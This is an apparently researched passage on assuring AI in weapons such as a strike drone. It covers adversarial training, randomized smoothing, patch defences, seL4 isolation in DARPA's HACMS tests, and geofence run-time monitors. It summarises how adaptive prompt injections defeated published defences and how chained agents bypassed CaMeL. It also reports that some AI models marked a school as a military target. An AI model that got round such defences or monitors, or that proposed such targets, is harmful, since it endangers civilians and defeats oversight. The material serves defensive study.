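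Stability can be the wrong property to prove. A certificate against printed patches might guarantee that no change to any 400 pixels alters the label, but the label should change if those pixels now show a white flag.

Certificates also cover far fewer changes to the input than an enemy can make. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the verifier must prove that an indoor robot's network gives the same label when the camera moves, and the winner solved 99 of 100 questions. Some of the movements are a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers in a fifth of a microsecond. Each certificate also applies only to small changes to one picture, so certificates for test pictures do not cover what the camera will see on a mission. Randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, can handle larger networks, but it also certifies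 only that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input.

Narrower properties can be specified, however, and some are worth proving. One benchmark uses an aerospace company's networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One of the company's rules is that the estimate must stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 claims about these networks, proving 45 and refuting 17, so engineers can see where the networks need work. In another benchmark, a learned controller has to keep a simulated quadrotor stable, and the two best tools proved 68 claims and refuted 12. The simulation uses a small network in place of the physics of flight, so these proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as the simulation is accurate.

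The drone's makers could write similar rules for the recogniser. For example, a rule could require that no target score above 0.9 when every pixel is within five brightness levels of black. This rule is fully specified in terms of pixels, and proving that the recogniser satisfies it would rule out firing because of a covered lens. Such rules can remove particular dangerous errors, but they leave the recogniser's main job unverified.

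A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define what the pictures look like. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Because the correct distance is an input to the generator, a verifier can prove that the estimate is accurate, not merely stable. The best tools solved 20 of 21 questions, on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. But the generator is also a trained network, and the proof covers only scenes it can draw. A similar proof for the drone would not cover a tank under a fishing net if the generator had never learned to draw one.

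## Hardening and repairing a trained network

No proof covers the recogniser's main task, so its makers have to reduce its errors in other ways. They can train it on examples of attacks, change how it processes each picture, or filter its inputs. If it still fails in service, they usually have to retrain it, which is harder for an army at war than for a software company.

### Training on the worst case

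*Adversarial training* moves the attacker's search for the largest error into the training itself. If $S(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of picture $x_i$ that the makers want to resist, training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f_w(x'),\,y_i)$$

For each batch of training pictures, the computer does the following.

1. It starts from a random point within the permitted limit around each picture.
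2. It calculates how the error responds to each pixel, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.
3. It repeats step 2, often about ten times.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels.

Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary weight update, so ten steps multiply the computing needed for training by roughly 11. The linear recogniser described earlier needs no search, because the worst change lowers a tank's score by exactly $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training is then the same as ordinary training with every tank's score reduced by that amount. In a deep network, the search only approximates the maximum, so a better search may find a more damaging picture.

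The hardened network usually does worse on ordinary pictures. Suppose a tank's outline gives the right label 95 percent of the time, and a faint texture spread over many pixels does so 99 percent of the time. An attacker can reverse the texture within the permitted limit but cannot change the outline. Ordinary training favours the texture, so the network is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary pictures and never under attack. Adversarial training favours the outline, so the network is right 95 percent of the time in both cases. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that putting more emphasis on robustness raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on ordinary pictures in two networks of different sizes.

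The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks networks by accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One leading network from 2023 correctly labelled 93.27 percent of unaltered pictures and 71.07 percent of attacked ones. Its developers had added 50 million computer-generated pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent under attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). That may still be close to the record, because none of the 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard for this test was published after 2024.

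The best ordinary networks mislabel fewer than 1 in 100 of these pictures. Hardening therefore adds about six errors per hundred ordinary pictures, and the attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of them. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with larger networks and more data, accuracy on attacked pictures would level off at around 90 percent. They estimate that human accuracy levels off there too, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

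Accuracy falls as the task gets harder. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a recent method that correctly classifies 86 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 48 percent under the strongest attack. With the same type of network and 100 categories instead of ten, the figures are 61 and 22 percent.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes the makers included in $S$. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a study that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of attack for each network, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. For the strike drone, training against a shift of eight brightness levels would do little against a printed pattern or a net. The makers can add simulated patterns to $S$, but only ones they anticipate.

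### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for most verifiers. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how much an attacker can alter the picture without changing that label.

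They measure an alteration by its Euclidean length $\ell$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the probability falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\ell}{\sigma}\right)$$

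where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which holds for every alteration shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, changing one from 0 to 1 is an alteration of length 1, which is inside the radius, but changing two this way gives a length of 1.41, which is outside. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the whole picture can shift each value by only about 0.003, less than one brightness level, and stay inside the radius.

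A visible patch is far outside the guarantee. Changing a 20 by 20 pixel area by half the full range in all three colours produces a perturbation of length 17.3, about 15 times the radius. For the guarantee to cover that patch with $p$ still at 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation more than seven times the difference between black and white, and no network could recognise anything through it.

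Even noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ hides a lot of detail, so smoothed networks lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Cohen and colleagues tested one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It was correct and certified against alterations shorter than 0.5 on 49 percent of the photographs.

The vote also takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is above 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. A drone that processes 30 pictures a second would have to run the network more than 20,000 times a second.

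### Defences against patches

A patch can change its pixels by any amount but covers only part of the picture, and some defences use that limit to guarantee a result. Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 that the network classify one narrow vertical band at a time, with each result counting as a vote for a label. Suppose the picture is 224 columns wide and each band has 19 columns, with one band starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 columns wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands. At worst, each of those 50 votes switches from "tank" to the same rival label, which cuts the lead by two. If "tank" leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern.

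Narrow bands show very little of a vehicle, so this method loses a lot of accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) instead covers part of the picture with one mask at a time, placing the masks so that at least one hides any patch up to a chosen size. If the masked pictures get different labels, the method adds a second mask to each picture whose label differs from the majority. A wrong label caused by the patch will change once the second mask hides the patch. The guarantee holds for any picture that the network labels correctly under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and guaranteed correct labels for 62.1 percent against a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture.

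Two percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. That guarantee does not cover a larger patch or several patches. Masking cannot work against camouflage netting over a whole tank, because a mask large enough to cover the net would hide the tank too.

### Filtering the input

A filter checks or cleans an input before it reaches the main network. Filters are easy to install because the main network stays the same. But many are themselves neural networks, so an attacker can search for an input that defeats the filter and the main network together.

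*Diffusion purification* adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating network, to try to remove any attack pattern along with the noise. Early tests looked good, but Talluri describes later work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that those tests had miscalculated how changing each pixel affects the error through the many cleaning steps, and had tried too few random draws. When they corrected both mistakes, the protection collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

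A filter can still be useful because it stops crude attacks and gives defenders a record of attempted ones. In a weapon, though, false alarms also matter, because a filter that rejects every unusual picture may reject one of a tank in smoke.

### Why published defences fail

An attacker can study a defence after its designer publishes it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, using attacks adapted to each one. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

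Several kinds of defence failed. Marking the trusted part of the text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted part, had held the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to as little as 1 percent, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained on known injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent when the attacks were adapted. Three of four filters let through more than 90 percent of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. One defence relied on a test that was meant to be secret, but attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the test and 95 percent with it.

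The study assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and it measured whether they could break a defence, not how much effort that took. An enemy with one chance to plant a document may be much less successful. But the original tests were plainly too easy, since they showed only that a defence stopped the attacks its designers had in mind.

Image recognition had gone through the same cycle years earlier. In 2018 researchers broke seven newly published defences, and in 2020 another group broke 13 whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the search for attacks ran inside the training loop, instead of relying on a fixed collection of old attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack in that search.

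Attackers need less knowledge than the 2025 study might suggest. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve an injection, with each version's success rate as the only feedback. The table shows results for four defences on an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
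|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Blocks text that resembles an injected instruction | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Blocks text that resembles an injected instruction | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions from the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the assistant to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the assistant needed, which cut its completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. Vague requests made attacks easier. Adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17 percent of the time when the user specified the whole task and 54 percent when the user told the assistant to do whatever a document said. An officer who asks for the fuel stocks at three named depots is therefore safer than one who asks the software to read the morning's reports and act on them.

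Newer models resist attacks much better, but attackers are also improving. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood them in only six, although attackers in Gray Swan's tests had beaten it 9.2 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

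Stronger attacking models succeeded far more often. With 150 attempts per scenario, weaker Gemini models almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A command system that passes its tests may therefore fail against later, stronger attackers even if its own software hasn't changed.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model, so these figures do not describe Google's products as sold. The injected instructions were also for harmless actions, so training models to refuse dangerous ones did not help. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, each resisted injection in only one scenario. An army that runs such a model on its own computers gets a fixed copy to inspect, but on this evidence it gives up a lot of resistance to injection.

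### Separating instructions from data

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, so they limit what can happen as a result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the problem with buffer overflows, which operating systems counter in a similar way, by marking memory as either writable or executable so that incoming data cannot run as code. A language model has no such marking to separate data from instructions.

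The programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models. Suppose an intelligence officer asks command software to summarise a folder of captured documents and send the summary to the targeting staff. A *planner* model receives only this request and writes the steps for carrying it out. A *reader* model is given the documents and can return text, but it cannot use email or any other tool. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds an ordinary program that carries out the plan, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and blocks uses that a policy forbids.

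If one of the documents contains an instruction to send the summary to another address, the model that reads it may follow the instruction and write something strange, but the plan contains no step that sends anything there. The protection comes from program logic that engineers can check, so it does not depend on the model resisting the instruction. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

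It also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. The planner cannot react to what the documents contain, so it struggles with tasks whose next step depends on them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner had to write out in advance what to do in each possible situation, and the average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five for simpler office tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models without the restriction. Looser restrictions can reduce usefulness less. Progent and ROPE, two other systems that Ma and colleagues tested, lowered it by at most seven percentage points.

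Separation also does not ensure that the data are true. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake button on a web page could mislead the reader about what was on the screen, causing the agent to follow a harmful branch of its own plan. Similarly, in targeting, if a hidden instruction makes the reader put a certain depot last on a list, the false ranking is only text, and an approved plan will deliver it to the commander.

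Agents that are protected individually can become vulnerable when they are connected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), one agent summarised a database that contained a hidden instruction and passed the summary to another agent as part of a request. The receiving agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider, even though both agents used CaMeL. Sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels fixed this. Across the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with separate channels. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

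### Correcting a trained network

The drone's radio parser read past the end of short messages, and adding a length check fixed it. A recogniser that misses tanks under fishing nets cannot be fixed by adding a line of code. Its makers have to collect and label pictures of such tanks, retrain the network, convert the new weights for the drone's computer, test the result and load it onto every drone.

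Retraining a network can introduce errors on inputs it used to handle correctly. Suppose the old recogniser labels 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the retrained recogniser labels 9,600 correctly. The retraining may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200. If most of the new errors are buses labelled as tanks, the army should reject the retrained recogniser despite its higher score. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, in which cars trained on crash data learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

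Sotoudeh and Thakur offer a more exact method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). If only the last layer of a network changes, the network's scores depend linearly on that layer's weights. Each requirement, such as "picture 17 must score higher for tank than for truck", becomes a linear inequality. A solver can then find the smallest change to the weights that meets every requirement, or show that none exists. The guarantee covers only the pictures named in the requirements. The repaired network may label other pictures differently than before, so its makers still have to repeat the wider tests.

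Repeated tests lose value if the makers keep retraining the network until it passes the same set of pictures, because they are then fitting it to the test. Under federal purchasing guidance summarised in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the vendor should not have access to the data used for independent evaluations. For a weapon, someone therefore has to keep collecting fresh pictures of enemy vehicles and withhold some of them from the people training the network.

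### Which obstacles money or a contract can remove

Armies face further obstacles to repair, and only some of them are technical.

| Obstacle | Main cause | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No single line to correct | Technical | No general remedy |
| Retraining changes other behaviour | Technical | Money for wider tests finds the damage but does not prevent it |
| Nobody has pictures of the enemy's new equipment or camouflage | Technical | Faster collection after the first encounter |
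| Pictures exist but are scattered, unlabelled or classified | Money and rules | Labelling staff, clearances and secure training computers |
| The on-board computer is small | Technical on cheap drones, money on larger ones | Better chips or a larger aircraft |
| Jamming cuts the link | Technical | Fibre-optic cable, or updates before launch |
| A captured drone reveals the model | Technical | Encryption and anti-tamper hardware, which gain time |
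| The whole fleet shares one set of weights | Money | Several separately trained networks, each with its own tests |
| The vendor holds the weights, the data or the right to change them | Contract | Rights and repair deadlines agreed before purchase |

The shortage of data has two causes. Steckler notes that the self-driving company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and that nothing comparable exists for unfamiliar battlefields. The enemy can also change its behaviour to make the collected data less useful, and nobody can collect pictures of a disguise that the enemy has not used yet. In one test, US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. If the camera had been retrained on boxes, they would presumably have tried something else.

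Armies also fail to use data they already have. The manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to US Army programmes, said in 2024 that the Army's data were scattered and unlabelled. Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said in GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* that the toughest challenge was adoption, including getting AI the material it needs within the right security enclave. More staff and different rules could fix much of this. Declassifying pictures of enemy equipment is a harder choice because the pictures may reveal how someone obtained them.

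Some defences that work in a laboratory can't run on small on-board computers. According to Steckler, the best object detectors for on-board use already perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Smoothing would add hundreds of extra runs. A large aircraft can carry a faster processor and several kinds of sensor, but a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once usually can't.

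The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, advises US forces to assume that their links will be degraded or intermittent. Technicians can still update a strike drone by loading new weights over a cable before launch. Pictures from a failed strike are harder to recover. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, so their last pictures can reach the operator.

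Capture limits how long a repair is useful. An enemy who recovers one updated drone can resume the search for failures on the new weights. Encryption makes this harder, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the enemy also captures the key or a chip that holds it. A successful search is more useful to the enemy when more drones share those weights. An army could train five different recognisers and spread them across the fleet. Attacks usually weaken when transferred to another network, so this would probably reduce the damage without stopping every attack, but the army would have to run five sets of tests after every update.

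Contracts are, in principle, the easiest obstacle to remove. An army that buys only the right to run a recogniser may have to wait for the vendor to retrain it, at the vendor's price. GAO reports that proposals for AI to help crews of the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected the fees. Officials running other AI projects told GAO that the government should prioritise owning the data over buying the algorithm. This makes sense for repair, since an army with the labelled pictures can hire another company to train a replacement. If it has only the weights, it can inspect the network but may be unable to retrain it properly.

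The Pentagon's Maven programme began without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly, and its officials then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They told GAO that they were adding performance requirements to the next contracts. For the strike drone, the army would want the contract, from the start, to give it the weights, the training pictures and the training program, and to set a deadline for delivering a retrained network after a reported failure. The deadline has to leave time for new tests, or the vendor will skip them to meet it.

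## Containing parts that cannot be verified

Nobody can prove that the drone's recogniser labels pictures correctly, and few weapons makers will verify every line of the commercial software that runs beside it. Engineers can still limit the damage when one of these parts fails or an attacker takes it over. *Isolation* keeps that part from reaching the others. A *run-time monitor*, a simple and separately checked program, overrides the part when it is about to cross a limit.

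### How isolation works

On many small drones, all the software shares one memory, so an attacker who breaks into the video program can rewrite the autopilot. Isolation divides the software into partitions. For example, the strike drone could run Linux and the recogniser in one partition and the firing check in another.

1. At start-up, the kernel gives each partition its own stretch of memory and a set of *capabilities*, which are permissions to use particular devices, memory or message channels.
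2. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, a circuit in the processor compares the address with the partition's allotment. If the address lies outside, the processor blocks the instruction and returns control to the kernel.
3. To send a message to the other partition, a program has to ask the kernel, which first checks that the sender has the capability for that channel.

An attacker who controls Linux, with its millions of lines of code, therefore still has to get past the much smaller kernel. If that kernel is seL4, its proof covers this separation.

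The recogniser needs one open channel to the firing check, because the drone could not fire without it. If the recogniser sends "tank, 0.97" over that channel, the kernel delivers the message even if there is no tank.

### The HACMS tests

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested isolation in three 18-month phases on a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

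The programme began by letting a professional red team attack the unmodified vehicles for six weeks, with access to the documents and source code. Fisher and colleagues report that the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to *HACMS*, a later DARPA summary of the programme.

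In the first phase, the engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They used Ivory, a new programming language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows, and added a module to detect floods of radio messages. The new version lacked some of the old features, including about a fifth of the satellite-guided route-following. The red team then had six weeks to disrupt it by radio and failed.

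In the second phase, the engineers worked on a more realistic problem, since few owners of an existing weapon can rewrite most of its software. They added a second computer to the quadcopter to handle communications and used seL4 to divide that computer into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground station, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way.

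This time DARPA gave the red team administrator control of the Linux partition, so the attackers could run any code there. After six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disrupted either vehicle's flight. They also launched an attack from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. The camera program failed completely, but everything needed for flight kept working.

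The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software. DARPA says the red team later repeated its attack on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and again could not leave its partition. Cofer and colleagues describe two other in-flight attacks that the final software stopped. The first used an infected maintenance device in a USB socket to try to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The second used tampered camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

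By the illustration used earlier for red teams, attackers who need 1,000 hours on average to find a flaw have only a 21 percent chance of finding it in six 40-hour weeks. The six-week HACMS test is stronger evidence than this figure suggests, because the attackers had the source code, had easily beaten the original vehicles, and had to break a separation that engineers had proved. In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components, and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, even in a public challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference, but it does not say how hard anyone tried.

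The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its main tests excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle, though the flight demonstrations relaxed that rule by including an infected USB device. Jamming could still cut the radio link, so the engineers could only specify what the aircraft should do when it lost contact. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because the verified mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The strike drone's makers would need to check that no other path, such as a maintenance port, bypassed a similar barrier.

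### Harmful orders in the correct form

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because designers cannot decide in advance what a commander will need. Their software checks who sent a message and whether its form is valid. They write that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, studied what such an attacker could do with valid commands. Their examples use MAVLink, a common drone protocol with more than 300 commands. One attack opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. Another changes several flight-control settings to values that are each permitted but together make the drone crash. A third exploits faulty handling of route uploads, so that the drone later follows parts of an old mission.

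HACMS-style isolation lets all these commands through because they are correctly formed and come from an authenticated sender. Amorim and colleagues therefore added a monitor that checks each command against the drone's state and earlier messages. For example, it allows the parachute command only if the drone is not climbing. The monitor also needs the isolation, because without it an attacker who controlled the drone's network software could bypass the monitor.

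In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. With one autopilot, isolation and monitoring together raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds. With another, they raised it from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, almost entirely because of the isolation. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 35 centimetres in 6.9 milliseconds, so the delay seems tolerable.

The detection result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had written rules for those same three attacks. They did not measure how the monitor handled unfamiliar attacks or how often it blocked legitimate commands. They acknowledge that a skilled operator might deliberately break the parachute rule to slow down before a head-on crash. Such rules would not stop someone with a stolen control station from ordering a strike on a bus at a permitted place and time.

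### How a monitor takes over

The last phase of HACMS added a *geofence*, a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a defined area even if other software fails or is compromised. The engineers proved the helicopter's version correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The strike drone could also use a geofence.

1. The complex controller, which may include a neural network, proposes a command such as "continue straight ahead".
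2. The monitor calculates where the drone would go if it obeyed for a moment and then began a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn.
3. If that whole path stays inside the area, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and starts the turn.
5. The monitor returns control when the controller's proposals are safe again.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft cannot stop at a line. The radius of a level turn is

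$$R = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the bank angle. At 50 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, $R$ is about 255 metres. A drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. If the monitor checked only whether the drone was inside the area now, it would act too late.

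The monitor can check a command without analyzing how the controller produced it. The same check applies whether a bad command comes from an error in the network's weights or from an attacker's code, so the monitor can be short enough to verify even if the controller has millions of weights.

A sudden switch to the backup manoeuvre can spoil a mission that was only briefly near a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that blends the two commands instead. If $m$ is the smallest margin along the predicted backup path, the aircraft receives

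$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{proposed command} + \lambda\times\text{backup command}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta m}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the monitor intervenes. With an illustrative value of 0.01 per metre, the backup command's weight is under 1 percent at a margin of 500 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and 100 percent at zero.

In September 2024, this monitor was flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can also fly. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above that range and then below it. The monitor passed all 14 tests over five flights. If the tests were independent trials of the same kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics.

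That mathematics models the aircraft as a single point with no wind acting on it. In the model, g-force never overshoots the commanded value, so capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the aircraft stays within 4 g. The real aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g because its controls took time to respond. Engineers can allow for such gaps by making the monitor's limit stricter than the real one, but they have to measure the gaps first.

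### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A has also flown with AI at the controls, in mock dogfights in 2023 that brought it within 2,000 feet of F-16s flown by human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI had learned in simulations with no rule against overstressing the aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights.

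More recent flights have given the AI real sensor data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the AI using a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights but does not give the number attempted. Also in April, a parallel programme tested safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their users set. The Air Force has published no results for those rules, and neither it nor Lockheed Martin reports any attempt to deceive the infrared sensor.

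*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier simulation in which a monitor, once its designers had tuned it, kept an X-62A flown by a neural network inside a geofence and away from other aircraft. For real flights, engineers have also relied on human pilots. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a plan for testing a neural network in formation flight with both a monitor and a human pilot ready to take over at any moment. Pilots who could disengage the AI were also aboard for missile-evasion tests in early 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The safe record of these flights is therefore little evidence of how safe a strike drone would be with no pilot and no radio link.

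### What a monitor can and cannot judge

Amoroso and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to restrict autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. A monitor can enforce some of these restrictions much better than others.

| Rule for the strike drone | What the monitor must know | Source of that information |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the permitted area | Position | Navigation receiver and gyroscopes |
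| Stop when the permitted time ends | Time | Onboard clock |
| Keep the warhead safe until the firing check passes | State of the arming circuit | The circuit itself |
| Attack only tanks | What the camera is looking at | The recogniser |
| Never attack people who are surrendering | What people are doing | The recogniser or a human |

Engineers can write the first three rules as comparisons between numbers and prove that the monitor applies them. An enemy may still falsify the position or the time. The last two rules require the monitor to interpret the scene. It could reuse the recogniser's label, which an enemy may have manipulated, or run its own recogniser, which would also lack a specification.

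A monitor can sometimes check a proposed target against a map instead of relying on a model's perception. Vals AI, an American company that tests AI models, showed several models satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. When Vals asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify military targets, it marked the school in 69 percent of responses, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's three models never marked it. A monitor with the school's outline on a no-strike map would block the strike whichever model proposed it. However, someone has to know that the building is a school and keep the map current, and the map cannot protect moving vehicles such as ambulances.

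### Second sensors, anomaly detectors and breaking off

A second sensor can catch the first one's errors if it fails on different scenes. Suppose the drone's ordinary camera mistakes 2 percent of trucks for tanks and its thermal camera 5 percent. If the errors are independent and the drone fires only when both cameras report a tank, it will misjudge 0.1 percent of trucks. But if the thermal camera also misjudges half of the trucks that the ordinary camera gets wrong, the figure rises to 1 percent. An enemy will try to create that overlap, for example with a heated decoy. Requiring agreement also makes the drone overlook more real tanks. If each camera alone recognises 90 percent of tanks and their misses are independent, both will recognise only 81 percent.

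Navigation sensors can check each other too. Gyroscopes and accelerometers let the drone estimate its movement without radio signals, but the estimate drifts, so the drone regularly corrects it using satellite signals. Suppose it does this every ten seconds and accepts a disagreement of up to 20 metres between the two positions. False satellite signals could then move the drone's apparent position by just under two metres a second without raising an alarm, which adds up to more than a kilometre in ten minutes. A tighter tolerance would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms when the sensors drifted. Amorim and colleagues describe stealthy attacks as extremely difficult to detect, even for anomaly detectors that compare a drone's behaviour with the laws of physics.

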